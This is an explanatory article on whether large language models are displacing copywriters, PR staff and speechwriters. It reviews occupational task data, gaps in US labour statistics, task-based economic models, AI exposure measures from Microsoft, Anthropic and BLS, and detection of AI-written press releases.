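# Is AI displacing copywriters, public relations staff and speechwriters? The evidence so far

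## Who writes for a living, and what displacement would mean

Copywriters, public relations (PR) staff and speechwriters are paid to write on someone else's behalf. Copywriters write text that sells a product or service, such as advertisements, web pages and sales emails. PR staff look after an organisation's standing with the press and the public, and much of what they write is press releases, newsletters and social media posts. Speechwriters draft speeches for politicians and executives. People in all of these jobs now use large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can draft, edit and summarise on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one.

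People in these trades often claim that AI has already taken the low end of professional writing and that the rest may follow. Sharon O'Dea, who advises organisations on digital communications, made a version of this claim in Strategic's *Comms has a Cope Problem* (2026), arguing that AI text only has to satisfy a buyer who would otherwise have paid a professional. O'Dea gives the example of a friend, a professional speechwriter, who used to earn extra money from wedding speeches and eulogies but no longer gets that work because ChatGPT is free and good enough. O'Dea does not expect mass layoffs, but does expect employers to leave vacancies open, shrink their recruitment plans and tell the remaining staff to make better use of their software.

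The claim that AI is displacing writers conflates substitution and displacement, which need different evidence. A task is one piece of work within a job, such as drafting a press release, and a role is the whole job. Substitution means that AI does a task that someone previously paid a person to do. Displacement means that a person loses paid work because of AI, through fewer commissions, fewer hires, lower pay or the abolition of a role. A press officer who drafts releases with ChatGPT and spends the saved hour phoning reporters has experienced substitution without displacement.

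### What fills the working week

Drafting is a smaller part of these jobs than their names suggest. O*NET OnLine's *Writers and Authors*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists twenty tasks for the group that includes copywriters. By a rough count, six consist of producing new text. Most of the others come before or after the draft, such as discussing the product with the client, reading consumer surveys, interviewing people to find out which features to promote, presenting ideas, revising, and submitting the result for approval. In the same entry, 88% of workers reported constant contact with other people.

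That list fits a copywriter at an advertising agency better than a freelancer hired to write forty product descriptions to set specifications. Drafting may be nearly the freelancer's whole job, so cheaper drafting can affect two people with the same job title very differently.

O*NET OnLine's *Public Relations Specialists* also gives each task an importance score out of 100. Answering requests from the media scores highest, at 89. Writing press releases scores 85, as does updating websites and social media accounts. Advising other managers scores 80, coaching people to speak for the organisation 79, editing newsletters and similar publications 73, and preparing or delivering speeches 59. The scores don't measure hours, so we can't use them to work out how much of the week AI might free up.

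The article *Learn to write and you'll have a job for life* draws on a 2019 survey by the Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), the UK professional body, which predates current AI tools. Copywriting and editing were the most common task for 57% of respondents. The share was 73% among those in junior roles and 50% among those in senior ones. If AI takes over drafting, junior staff could therefore lose more of their work than senior staff.

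Senior PR staff may be writing less than they used to. According to CIPR's *State of the Profession 2024* (2024), they now spend most of their time managing people and resources, whereas in 2022 heads of communications and associate directors mostly wrote and edited. CIPR interprets this as PR winning recognition as a management function. The shift could also come from the use of AI for drafting, or from a change in who answered the survey, which had 2,016 respondents in 2024 and 886 in 2022.

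A speechwriter's work depends heavily on access to the speaker. The linguist Gwynne Mapes studied American speechwriters through interviews with twenty people, a training course and drafts of real speeches. In *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, Mapes cites the rhetoric scholar Martin Medhurst, who says access matters most when the speaker decides what to say, when the draft is nearly final, and when advisers and officials vet it. Between those stages, many people edit the text. Medhurst describes how changing a term in the second draft can lead to a new paragraph by the fifth and eventually to the loss of the original sentiment. In government, such edits can amount to making policy.

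Speechwriters' jobs involve more than writing speeches. In the Professional Speechwriters Association's *The Numbers Behind the Words* (2020), 83% of respondents also worked on executive communications in general, and half worked on external communications. Respondents named too little preparation time with the speaker as a frustration. Independent speechwriters also sell more than the writing. Respondents to the association's *Speechwriters Speak* (2024) said their fees covered research, advice on the audience, and handling a client's internal arguments over content. Of those who charged by the project, roughly a third charged $2,000–$5,000 for a 20-minute speech, a third $5,000–$10,000, and a third $10,000–$20,000, though the association warned that the trade is too small to yield statistically valid pay figures.

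### Why AI reached routine writing first

Developers train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside the model to gradually improve its predictions. In the process, the model learns the patterns of many kinds of document. Further training makes it follow instructions, so a user can describe a text in ordinary words and receive a draft within seconds.

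Routine writing, meaning short, standard text that needs little reporting, access or judgement, suits this process well. Examples are product descriptions and the articles that companies publish to attract visitors from search engines. The training text contains many examples of these formats. The buyer can usually fit all the necessary facts into the request and check the result in a minute or two, and a dull sentence does little harm. Buyers of such text often weren't looking for excellence. O'Dea remarks in Strategic that most organisations have only ever paid for a newsletter that goes out on time and doesn't get anyone sued.

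A major speech is harder for a model to draft, mainly because the model may not have the facts and decisions it needs. They may exist only in the speaker's head, or two departments may still disagree about them. The client can partly remove this obstacle. A chief executive who dictates an hour of opinions into a chatbot has supplied much of what a speechwriter would have asked for.

Press releases fall somewhere in between. The format is standard, but the facts often need clearance and the wording can matter to investors or lawyers. AI use has still spread quickly. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reported that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, the largest US distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, roughly double the rate a year earlier. The count comes from Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, and its accuracy depends on that software.

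### How US statistics sort these workers

It is hard to track whether copywriters are losing work because the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does not give them their own occupational code. The BLS's *Writers and Authors* places them under code 27-3043 with speechwriters, novelists, playwrights, screenwriters, biographers and bloggers. The group excludes journalists, technical writers and PR specialists, but it is still very mixed. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists "blurb writer", "short story writer" and "user experience writer" as alternative titles for the occupation.

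The Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine page *Poets, Lyricists and Creative Writers* lists literary writers' tasks separately, but gives pay and employment figures only for writers and authors as a whole. In those figures, a good year for screenwriters could offset a collapse in advertising copywriting, and a bad year for film production could lower the total and be mistaken for an effect of AI.

PR specialists have their own code, 27-3031, which makes them easier to follow. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Public Relations Specialists* lists drafting speeches for top executives among their duties. A communications officer who spends half the week on an agency head's speeches could reasonably fall under either code, and neither yields a count of speechwriters. The overlap matters because many speechwriters work inside larger organisations. In the 2020 survey by the Professional Speechwriters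 Association, 48% were in the public sector, 31% in the private sector and 21% freelance.

The larger gap in the data is self-employed writers. About 65% of writers and authors work for themselves, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or some 91,000 people based on a total of 140,300 jobs in 2025. Surveys of employers miss them, and the Bureau's wage survey does not collect their pay. The official median wage for writers therefore covers only the roughly one-third who have an employer, and it could stay the same even if freelance fees halved.

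Household surveys, in which the government asks people about their work, do reach the self-employed, but they still count a freelancer who has lost half her clients as a working writer. Payroll data suit PR much better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of the five largest groups of employers for PR specialists does not include the self-employed, though the smallest group on it accounts for only 7% of jobs.

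### Five outcomes that people confuse

"AI is taking writers' jobs" can refer to at least five different events, each of which shows up in different data. The first event in the table below is substitution, and the other four are displacement if AI is the cause.

| What happens | Data that could detect it | What those data can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a task that a person used to do | Usage records from AI companies, surveys of workers, AI-text detectors | Whether anyone lost income |
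| A freelancer loses a commission | Project and contract records from freelance platforms, writers' own accounts | Clients who hire privately, outside any platform |
| Pay per piece falls | Contract prices on platforms, surveys of fees | Losses that a change in the mix of jobs conceals |
| An employer never opens a vacancy | Job advertisements over time, payroll records of new hires | The employer's reason |
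| An employer abolishes a role | Payrolls, layoff notices, official employment counts | Whether AI was the cause or a convenient explanation |

Average pay per job can rise even when writers as a group earn less. Suppose a platform carries a hundred small jobs at $50 and ten large ones at $1,000, and AI eliminates the small jobs. The average price per job rises from about $136 to $1,000, while writers' total earnings fall by $5,000. A sound study therefore has to compare prices for similar work.

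People arguing about this in public often switch from one row to another without saying so. The PR Newswire figure of 48% that Aerts reported belongs in the first row. It counts a release even if a member of staff gathered the facts, rewrote the draft and cleared it with the lawyers, so it is compatible with no job losses. The wedding speeches that O'Dea's friend no longer writes belong in the second row. Official statistics would not show this loss, because the friend is still a speechwriter and has lost only a sideline.

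Vacancies that never open are even harder to observe. Everything-PR's *PR Jobs and AI* (2026) examined 50 American PR job advertisements in October 2026 and found that 47 mentioned writing, while 12 named AI skills or duties. Employers who are hiring evidently still want people who can write, usually as one of several tasks. But this sample contains no information about advertisements that employers decided not to place. Researchers would have to track the number of advertisements over several years to detect those, and even then an advertisement shows demand but doesn't prove that anyone was hired.

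### Other reasons writers lose work

A fall in commissions or hiring could have several causes, including AI, and their timing makes them hard to separate. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing costs more, companies tend to cut advertising and put off hiring, both of which reduce work for writers. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after ChatGPT would wrongly attribute some of that loss to AI.

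Falling media revenue affects writers more slowly. Newspapers and magazines with less income buy fewer articles, and journalists who lose that work may compete for copywriting, which pushes fees down. Agency mergers also remove jobs, since a combined firm rarely needs two teams for the same client. Offshoring moves work to writers in countries with lower pay, and the resulting job losses look much like automation in American payroll data.

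Changes to search engines are the hardest of these rival explanations to separate from AI. Many companies commissioned articles chiefly to appear high in search results. If a search engine changes its ranking rules, those articles can lose their readers, and the client stops ordering them. The same happens if the search engine answers the question with an AI summary at the top of the page. The writer then loses a commission because of AI, even though AI did not write the article in their place.

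Existing trade surveys seldom separate the effects of AI from other causes. O'Dea cites Jenni Field's review of ten years of research on internal communications teams, which found signs that teams were shrinking from 2023, especially in larger organisations. O'Dea adds that the surveys do not establish AI as the cause. In Britain, average full-time income among respondents to the CIPR survey fell from £56,340 in 2022 to £53,052 in 2024. New software arrived in those years, but the economy was also uncertain, and the make-up of the sample may have changed.

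To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. If copywriting commissions fall by 20% while commissions for work that AI does less well fall by 5%, the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 15 percentage points. The method accounts for interest rates fairly well, as long as they affect both groups about equally. It accounts much less well for a change in search rankings, which hurts people who write web articles but hardly affects the comparison group.

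## How automating a task can raise or lower employment

When AI takes over a task, employers may need more or fewer people for the surrounding work. Economists usually analyse this with a task-based model. In this model, making any product, such as a press release, involves several tasks, and each goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply.

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers it, because people no longer do the automated task. The productivity effect raises it when a cheaper product leads buyers to order more, which adds work on the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect also raises it, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. The second and third effects don't reliably make up for the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo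 attribute the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

Communications has gained new tasks before. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that US statistical agencies did not recognise social media manager as a job before 2005. AI might similarly create work for people who check machine-written text for false claims. But Autor and Thompson warn that the workers who benefit from new expertise are typically not the ones whose skills have just lost value.

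### A worked example

Suppose copywriters charge $50 an hour and spend ten hours on each piece, so a piece costs $500, and clients buy 100 pieces a year. AI then cuts the time to six hours, and competition between writers lowers the price in proportion, to $300.

The effect on writers' hours depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, the calculation has four steps:

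1. The price falls to 0.6 of its old level.
2. The number of pieces that clients buy rises to 0.6^(−e) times its old level.
3. Each piece now takes 0.6 of the hours it used to.
4. Total hours are pieces multiplied by hours per piece, so they change to 0.6 × 0.6^(−e), or 0.6^(1−e), of their old level.

| Elasticity (e) | Pieces bought | Writers' hours | Share of the old 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
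| 0.5 | 129 | 775 | 77% |
| 1 | 167 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 215 | 1,291 | 129% |

The same software therefore removes almost a quarter of the work in one market and adds more than a quarter in another. The economist Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that higher productivity can cause large layoffs if lower prices don't lead customers to buy more.

This calculation assumes that the AI costs nothing, that the text is as good as before, and that clients still hire a person for every piece. The assumed time saving is also on the high side. It raises output per hour by two-thirds, slightly above the 20–60% gains that *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports across controlled experiments. The result is in hours, not jobs. An employer who needs 23% fewer hours of writing could dismiss people, leave vacancies unfilled or give staff other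 work.

Another assumption is that writers pass on the whole saving. If they cut the price only to $400 and the elasticity is 1.5, clients buy about 140 pieces, which take 839 hours. Writers work 16% fewer hours than before but earn 12% more in total, because their effective hourly rate has risen to about $67.

Technologies that replace people but raise productivity only slightly, which *Automation and New Tasks* calls "so-so technologies", can reduce employment more than highly productive ones. Suppose AI replaces four of the writer's ten hours, worth $200, but the client spends $180 on licences and on a lawyer who corrects the errors. The cost of a piece falls by only 4%, to $480. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, clients buy just 6% more, and writers' hours fall by 36%.

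Elasticity probably differs a lot between kinds of writing. An online shop that could afford descriptions for only its best-selling products might, at a lower price, order them for the whole catalogue and then add versions for different countries. Demand would be elastic until the shop ran out of uses for more text. A listed company, by contrast, holds one annual meeting a year, and cheaper speeches give it no reason to hold another. If the number of speeches didn't change, e would be zero and speechwriters' hours would fall to 60%. Lower fees could bring in executives who used to write their own speeches, but probably not enough to make up the difference. These are guesses about how buyers behave, not measured elasticities.

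### When the client hires nobody

The formula leaves out clients who use AI to draft the text themselves. They compare the writer's fee with the cost of doing the work themselves, and may decide not to hire the writer even after a large price cut.

Suppose a shop owner who values her time at $60 an hour used to pay a writer $50 for a product description. The writer adopts AI and lowers the fee to $30. Briefing the writer takes the owner five minutes, or $5, so the description costs her $35 in all. Prompting a chatbot herself and checking the result takes ten minutes, or $10. The writer would have to charge less than $5 to win the job back on price. The comparison is different for an annual-meeting speech, because the chief executive's time costs far more and a careless sentence could upset investors.

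If clients now do a share d of the commissions themselves, writers' hours become (1−d) × 0.6^(1−e) times their old level. At an elasticity (e) of 1.5, the 29% gain in hours disappears once d reaches about 23%.

The types of text for which demand is most elastic may also be the easiest for clients to produce themselves. Suppose product descriptions have an elasticity of 1.5 but clients take 60% of the commissions in-house, while speeches have an elasticity of 0.2 and clients take only 10% in-house. Writers' hours fall to 52% of the old level for product descriptions and to 60% for speeches. The declines are similar, even though the number of product descriptions rises greatly and the number of speeches barely rises.

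Some clients may already be using ChatGPT to draft blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions that they would otherwise have commissioned. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork. They could not match ChatGPT users to Upwork clients, so they did not observe anyone making that choice.

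### Weak and strong bundles

The examples so far treat a piece of text as something a client can buy separately. But employers hire most employees for a task bundle, meaning the set of tasks that one person does together. AI may be able to do one of those tasks without being able to replace the person.

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do it alone, depending on the cost of separating the two. In a weak bundle, that cost is low, so AI takes over one task and leaves the worker with the other. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the cost is high, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker, who keeps a larger share of the revenue.

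In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in a job may be hard to separate. Employers may be unable to predict which task will come up next, so constant hand-offs between person and machine would cost too much. Doing one task may make someone better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan more accurately after talking to the patient. When several contributors produce something together, it is hard to tell who was responsible for a failure, so clients and regulators want a person to answer for the whole.

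Writing a freelance blog post is a weak bundle on all three counts. The client knows in advance what the job is. A writer who has never met the client's customers brings little knowledge from other tasks. The post appears under the company's name, so the company already takes the blame for mistakes. A copywriter who interviews customers and helps decide what the company should promise them has a stronger bundle, even if both jobs are billed as "web copy".

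An in-house communications job is a much stronger bundle of tasks. A reporter may call about a factory accident while the press officer is finishing a newsletter. A press officer also learns from years of answering reporters which sentence in a release will provoke an awkward question. If the wording turns out to be wrong, management wants to know who approved it. But this protection depends on how the employer divides the work, so it can vary within a department. If a team of five gives all its newsletters and web updates to its most junior member, that person has a weak bundle even though the others have strong ones.

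The two kinds of bundle can fare very differently within one occupation, as happened with travel agents. Garicano cites figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics showing that travel agents' employment is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies, however, rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Online booking took over the searching and ticketing, and most agents left. Strong bundles protected those who stayed, many of whom moved into planning expensive trips.

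Bundles of tasks can also weaken as AI improves. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk, Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can finish a task alone the "autonomy threshold". He considers unbundling the real threat to workers, because falling coordination costs could leave them with little of their original jobs. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Coy says AI is already crossing this threshold for writers and for coders who write well-specified functions. His claim is plausible for a writer who receives a brief and returns a text, but less so for a press officer.

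### Regrouping tasks into different jobs

Employers can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, assumes that a job's pay depends on its most expert task. Giving simple tasks to a highly paid person therefore wastes money. But if the employer passes them to somebody else, that person must first work out what has already happened. Employers set the boundaries of jobs by weighing the wasted pay against this extra work.

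In Gans's model, AI can move a task from one person to another without automating it. For example, a communications director might write the staff newsletter despite being paid too much for the task, because the director was in the meeting where managers agreed the news, and explaining it to a junior might take as long as writing it. If AI turned the meeting into a good briefing note, the junior could write the newsletter instead.

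AI could just as well move work to more senior staff. If using the software requires background knowledge, the director might draft the newsletter with AI in ten minutes and no longer need the junior. Gans shows that bundling tasks can protect the top job while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. An earlier summary of the paper, also by Gans, says that regrouping tasks can change which skills employers reward. For example, a press officer hired for clean prose might end up being paid mainly for staying calm with reporters.

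The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. AI can run several consecutive steps as a "chain", with a person checking only the last one. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't add a check, so an employer may give AI a step that a person does better.

Writing a blog post involves research, choosing an angle and drafting. Suppose an editor takes ten minutes each time she checks AI's work, and eight minutes to choose the angle herself. If she chooses the angle, she must check the research first and the draft afterwards, which takes 28 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps, she checks only the finished post. Even if half of the attempts fail and have to be redone, this takes her 20 minutes on average, so the time saved by letting AI choose the angle outweighs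 her better judgement.

In-house work has fewer such chains because phone calls, meetings and approvals separate the drafting steps. Demirer and colleagues found evidence across occupations and business processes that, among workflows with the same share of steps AI could do, AI did fewer of those steps when they were scattered. They had to use a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but they found similar results for business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence.

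The model also implies that better AI may change little for a while and then a lot. An employer has no reason to reorganise until the software can reliably handle a longer chain of steps, and then several steps can pass to AI at once. Slow change in communications departments so far would therefore be weak evidence that change will stay slow. The model does not predict whether the resulting jobs will be broader or narrower. AI reduces the skill each task requires, which makes broad jobs cheaper to fill, but it can also make hand-offs between workers easier, which favours narrower jobs.

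### Expert and inexpert tasks

Automating a task can raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on the task. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models occupations in which every worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. In the model, automating the inexpert tasks makes the remaining work harder on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. More people can do the remaining work if the expert tasks are automated, which lowers pay and raises employment.

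Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They used the vocabulary in each task's official description to measure how much expertise the task required, treating rare, specialised words as a sign of expert work. Computers automated routine tasks for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Inventory clerks lost their more specialised tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average real wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour.

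Proofreaders are closer to the writing trades. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), a report on a talk by Autor, proofreaders' wages rose and their numbers fell as the job lost simple tasks and gained expert ones. The job description no longer included placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, but it now included consulting reference books on grammar and composition. This happened before ChatGPT, which can also do much of the expert work.

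Whether a task is expert work depends on who does it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson note that proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. By the same reasoning, drafting a newsletter is a minor chore for a communications director, whose job becomes more specialised when AI takes it over. For someone who writes routine web copy, the ability to produce clean paragraphs kept competitors out. Once AI can produce them, any marketing assistant can do the job. More people may then do the work for less money, but official counts of writers would miss those with other job titles.

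The prediction that employment rises when expert tasks disappear depends on elastic demand. Autor and Thompson assume that an occupation's share of total output grows as it becomes more productive. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because higher productivity saturated the demand for their work. If companies want a limited number of web pages, AI could lower both copywriters' pay and their number. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, however much expertise those tasks required.

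### Predictions for copywriters, PR staff and speechwriters

| Mechanism | Freelance copywriters | In-house PR staff | Speechwriters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper production | More hours where demand is elastic, fewer where it is not | More text from the same staff, or fewer staff if employers want no more text | Fewer hours, since the number of speeches hardly changes |
| Clients draft for themselves | Fewer commissions, especially for short text that is easy to check | Fewer drafting requests from other departments | Loss of small private jobs first |
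| Cost of separating tasks | Loss of stand-alone pieces | Most jobs survive, with AI as a tool | Safe if close to the speaker, vulnerable if working only from a written brief |
| Regrouping of tasks | Editors take over whole posts with AI | Senior staff absorb drafting and junior roles disappear | Senior advisers draft for themselves and need fewer assistants |
| Change in expertise | Lower pay and more people doing the work | Higher pay but fewer jobs at the top, lower pay for juniors | Higher pay and fewer jobs if AI removes only the simpler drafting |

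Data on both pay and the number of commissions could help distinguish these mechanisms. If copywriting pay falls while more people do the work, AI has probably automated a task that required expertise. If pay and commissions both fall, a better explanation is that clients are drafting for themselves or that demand is inelastic. Higher average pay with fewer writers is harder to interpret, because losing the lowest-paid work would also raise the average.

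Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most models of this kind compare the labour market before a change with the market after everyone has adjusted, and leave out the period in between, when a copywriter may be unemployed or lack the skills for the new work. Even if demand for writing eventually grows enough to restore the lost hours, individual writers could lose income for years.

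## How much writing and communications work AI can do and already does

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually estimate it by rating each task on the occupation's O*NET list and averaging the ratings. Studies differ mainly in how they rate tasks, so the same task can get the top rating in one study and zero in another.

### Rating a press release

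O*NET lists writing press releases as a task of PR specialists. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that most later studies apply to such tasks. A task passes if access to a large language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, applied the test to a database of 19,265 tasks. In the scoring method that later researchers use most, a task scores 1 if it passes with the model alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software to pass, and 0 otherwise.

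Writing a press release would probably score 1, since a model can draft one from a page of notes within seconds. If PR specialists spend 20% of their time writing releases, and the researcher weights tasks by time, this task adds 20 percentage points to the occupation's exposure.

That figure reflects what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Observed exposure also accounts for actual use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its version in *Labor market impacts of AI* in March 2026. A task counts only if it passes the test above and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Anthropic gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which Claude assists a person.

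Writing press releases adds nothing to the PR specialist's score if people rarely ask Claude to do it at work. It adds 10 points if they often ask but always work on the draft with Claude, and the full 20 if companies have Claude produce releases automatically.

The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for can be wide. Eloundou's team rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, yet Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure was 33%.

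The theoretical scores also depend heavily on what counts as AI. The human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* judged that 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model on its own. With extra software and other kinds of generative AI, the figure rose to as much as 49%. Jobs that rely on writing skills tended to score higher. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the raters placed authors among 15 fully exposed occupations, alongside mathematicians and web designers.

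### Writers in Microsoft's data

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) studied how people used AI instead of asking raters what it could do. They analysed 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to activities from O*NET's list of 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. It did this once for the user's goal and once for what the AI did.

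The resulting "AI applicability score" for an occupation is a sum over its activities:

score = Σ (covered × completion × scope × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight reflects how important the activity is to the job. If writing promotional text carried 20% of a job's weight, with a completion rate of 90% and a scope of 60%, it would add 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.11, to the score. The published score averages the results for users' goals and for the AI's actions.

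Writers came third of 785 occupations, behind interpreters and historians.

| Occupation | Covered | Completion | Scope | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.850 | 0.841 | 0.603 | 0.454 | 3 |
| Technical writers | 0.826 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.373 | 13 |
| Editors | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.537 | 0.367 | 16 |
| PR specialists | 0.627 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 18 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.707 | 0.897 | 0.517 | 0.350 | 26 |

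PR specialists ranked high for a different reason than writers. On coverage alone they would have ranked 100th, because more of their work involves activities that people seldom use a chatbot for. They rose to 18th because Copilot did well at the activities it did cover, which mostly involve communicating. This is consistent with the view that AI can do the drafting in PR, but that much of the other work is still done without it.

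The group that combines advertising, marketing, PR and sales managers averaged 0.18, about half the score of PR specialists. If exposure does eventually lead to lost work, this difference suggests that junior communications staff are at greater risk than their managers.

The score of 0.454 depends on a 0.05% threshold that Tomlinson and colleagues chose to spread out the occupations' scores, so it does not mean that AI can do 45% of a writer's job. A different threshold would change all the scores. They show that with some thresholds almost nobody in the workforce has half of their work represented in the data, and with others almost everybody does. The ranking of occupations is much more stable than the scores, but it treats the official group of writers as a whole, so it cannot separate copywriters from poets.

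Sorting the conversations also took a good deal of judgement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of human annotators was about 0.51, and agreement between the software and the annotators was about 0.40. The data are also dated. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that models have improved dramatically since 2024, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do for a writer.

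### Marketing specialists in Anthropic's data

Anthropic's ranking of occupations by observed exposure to AI is rather different. CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* lists the top ten. Computer programmers rank first at 75%, and market research analysts and marketing specialists rank fifth at 65%. Writers, editors and PR specialists are not on the list, so none of them can have scored higher than the tenth occupation's 47%.

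This doesn't mean that AI is worse at writing than at market research. Tomlinson and colleagues note that Claude's users lean towards coding and mathematics, while ChatGPT's do more writing. A measure based only on Claude use could therefore miss much of the writing people use AI for. Anthropic also leaves out use unrelated to work, whereas Microsoft's data include personal writing, such as a letter someone asked Copilot to polish.

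The 65% figure is still relevant to copywriters, because companies often give marketing titles to people who write promotional text. But it applies to an occupation with about 846,000 employees in the 2023 federal figures that Microsoft used, and much of their work is analysing customers and sales.

### The federal exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined several of these measures into an official classification. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, using five sources:

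| Source | What it rates | Who or what did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether AI applications relate to the abilities a job requires | Survey respondents |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time for a task | Human experts and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Tasks in Claude use | Claude |
| Microsoft | Work activities in Copilot use | OpenAI models |

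Because the scores were on such different scales, BLS first converted each one to a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations that scored lower in the same source. It then took the median rank across the three theoretical measures and, separately, across the two that use observed data. Finally, it used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. Where a source lacked an occupation, BLS estimated the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

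The use of medians matters here because the theoretical measures disagree about where writers rank. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, ranked writers and authors only 138th, behind middle-school teachers (97th) and travel agents (100th). Their measure is based on the abilities a job draws on, and a teacher may need language as much as a novelist does. BLS used an earlier version of this measure, but a low rank on it would not pull the median down if the other two theoretical sources both ranked writers highly.

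According to the trade publication TechInformed, BLS placed 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, in the "very high" category. Judging by the data BLS used, writers, editors and PR specialists are probably among them. All three rank above 97% of occupations in Microsoft's data, and the human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* rated authors as fully exposed. Anthropic's lower scores make this less certain, particularly for editors and PR specialists.

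Agreement among the five sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them rely on the same definition of exposure and any mistakes in it would affect all three. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the framework that Eloundou's team devised, and Anthropic counts a task only if it passed that team's test. The theoretical ratings also assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023.

BLS also warns that all five sources treat a job as a collection of independent tasks. Their scores therefore don't reflect how easily a task can be separated from the rest of the job, and a freelance blogger and a press officer could get the same score for drafting.

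BLS states that its categories do not forecast employment. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the top category, but BLS projects that by 2035 employment will grow by nearly 4% for web developers and fall by 5% for customer service representatives. Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* also notes that, when occupations are divided into four equal groups by exposure, BLS projected growth from 2024 to 2034 in every group.

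### AI text in press releases

Exposure scores rely on ratings or on conversations with chatbots. Another approach is to look for AI text in what organisations publish, and press releases are convenient because distributors put out so many of them. The detection company Pangram Labs scanned 178,672 English-language releases on PR Newswire. Over the whole year, 34% of releases contained AI-generated text. The weekly share rose from 22% in August 2025 to a peak of 48% in June 2026, which is the figure Aerts reported.

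Only a quarter of the flagged releases were AI-generated throughout. These 15,205 releases made up 8.5% of everything Pangram scanned. The other flagged releases mixed human and AI text. The median flagged release was 52% AI-written, but most contained either very little AI text or only AI text.

AI use varied a lot by industry. In advertising, 64% of press releases contained AI text and 41% were written entirely by AI. In banking and financial services, the figures were 25% and 7%. In financial technology, which has many tiny start-ups, they were 44% and 12%. PRWeb and Newswire.com, two cheaper distributors that serve small businesses, had nearly double PR Newswire's overall rate. Small firms are the least likely to employ a press officer, so some of this text may have replaced writing by the owner or an agency.

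One issuer, HelloNation, put out about one in seven of the fully AI-generated releases in the sample. It publishes marketing articles on behalf of local businesses, and Pangram classified 2,198 of its 2,265 sampled releases as fully AI-generated.

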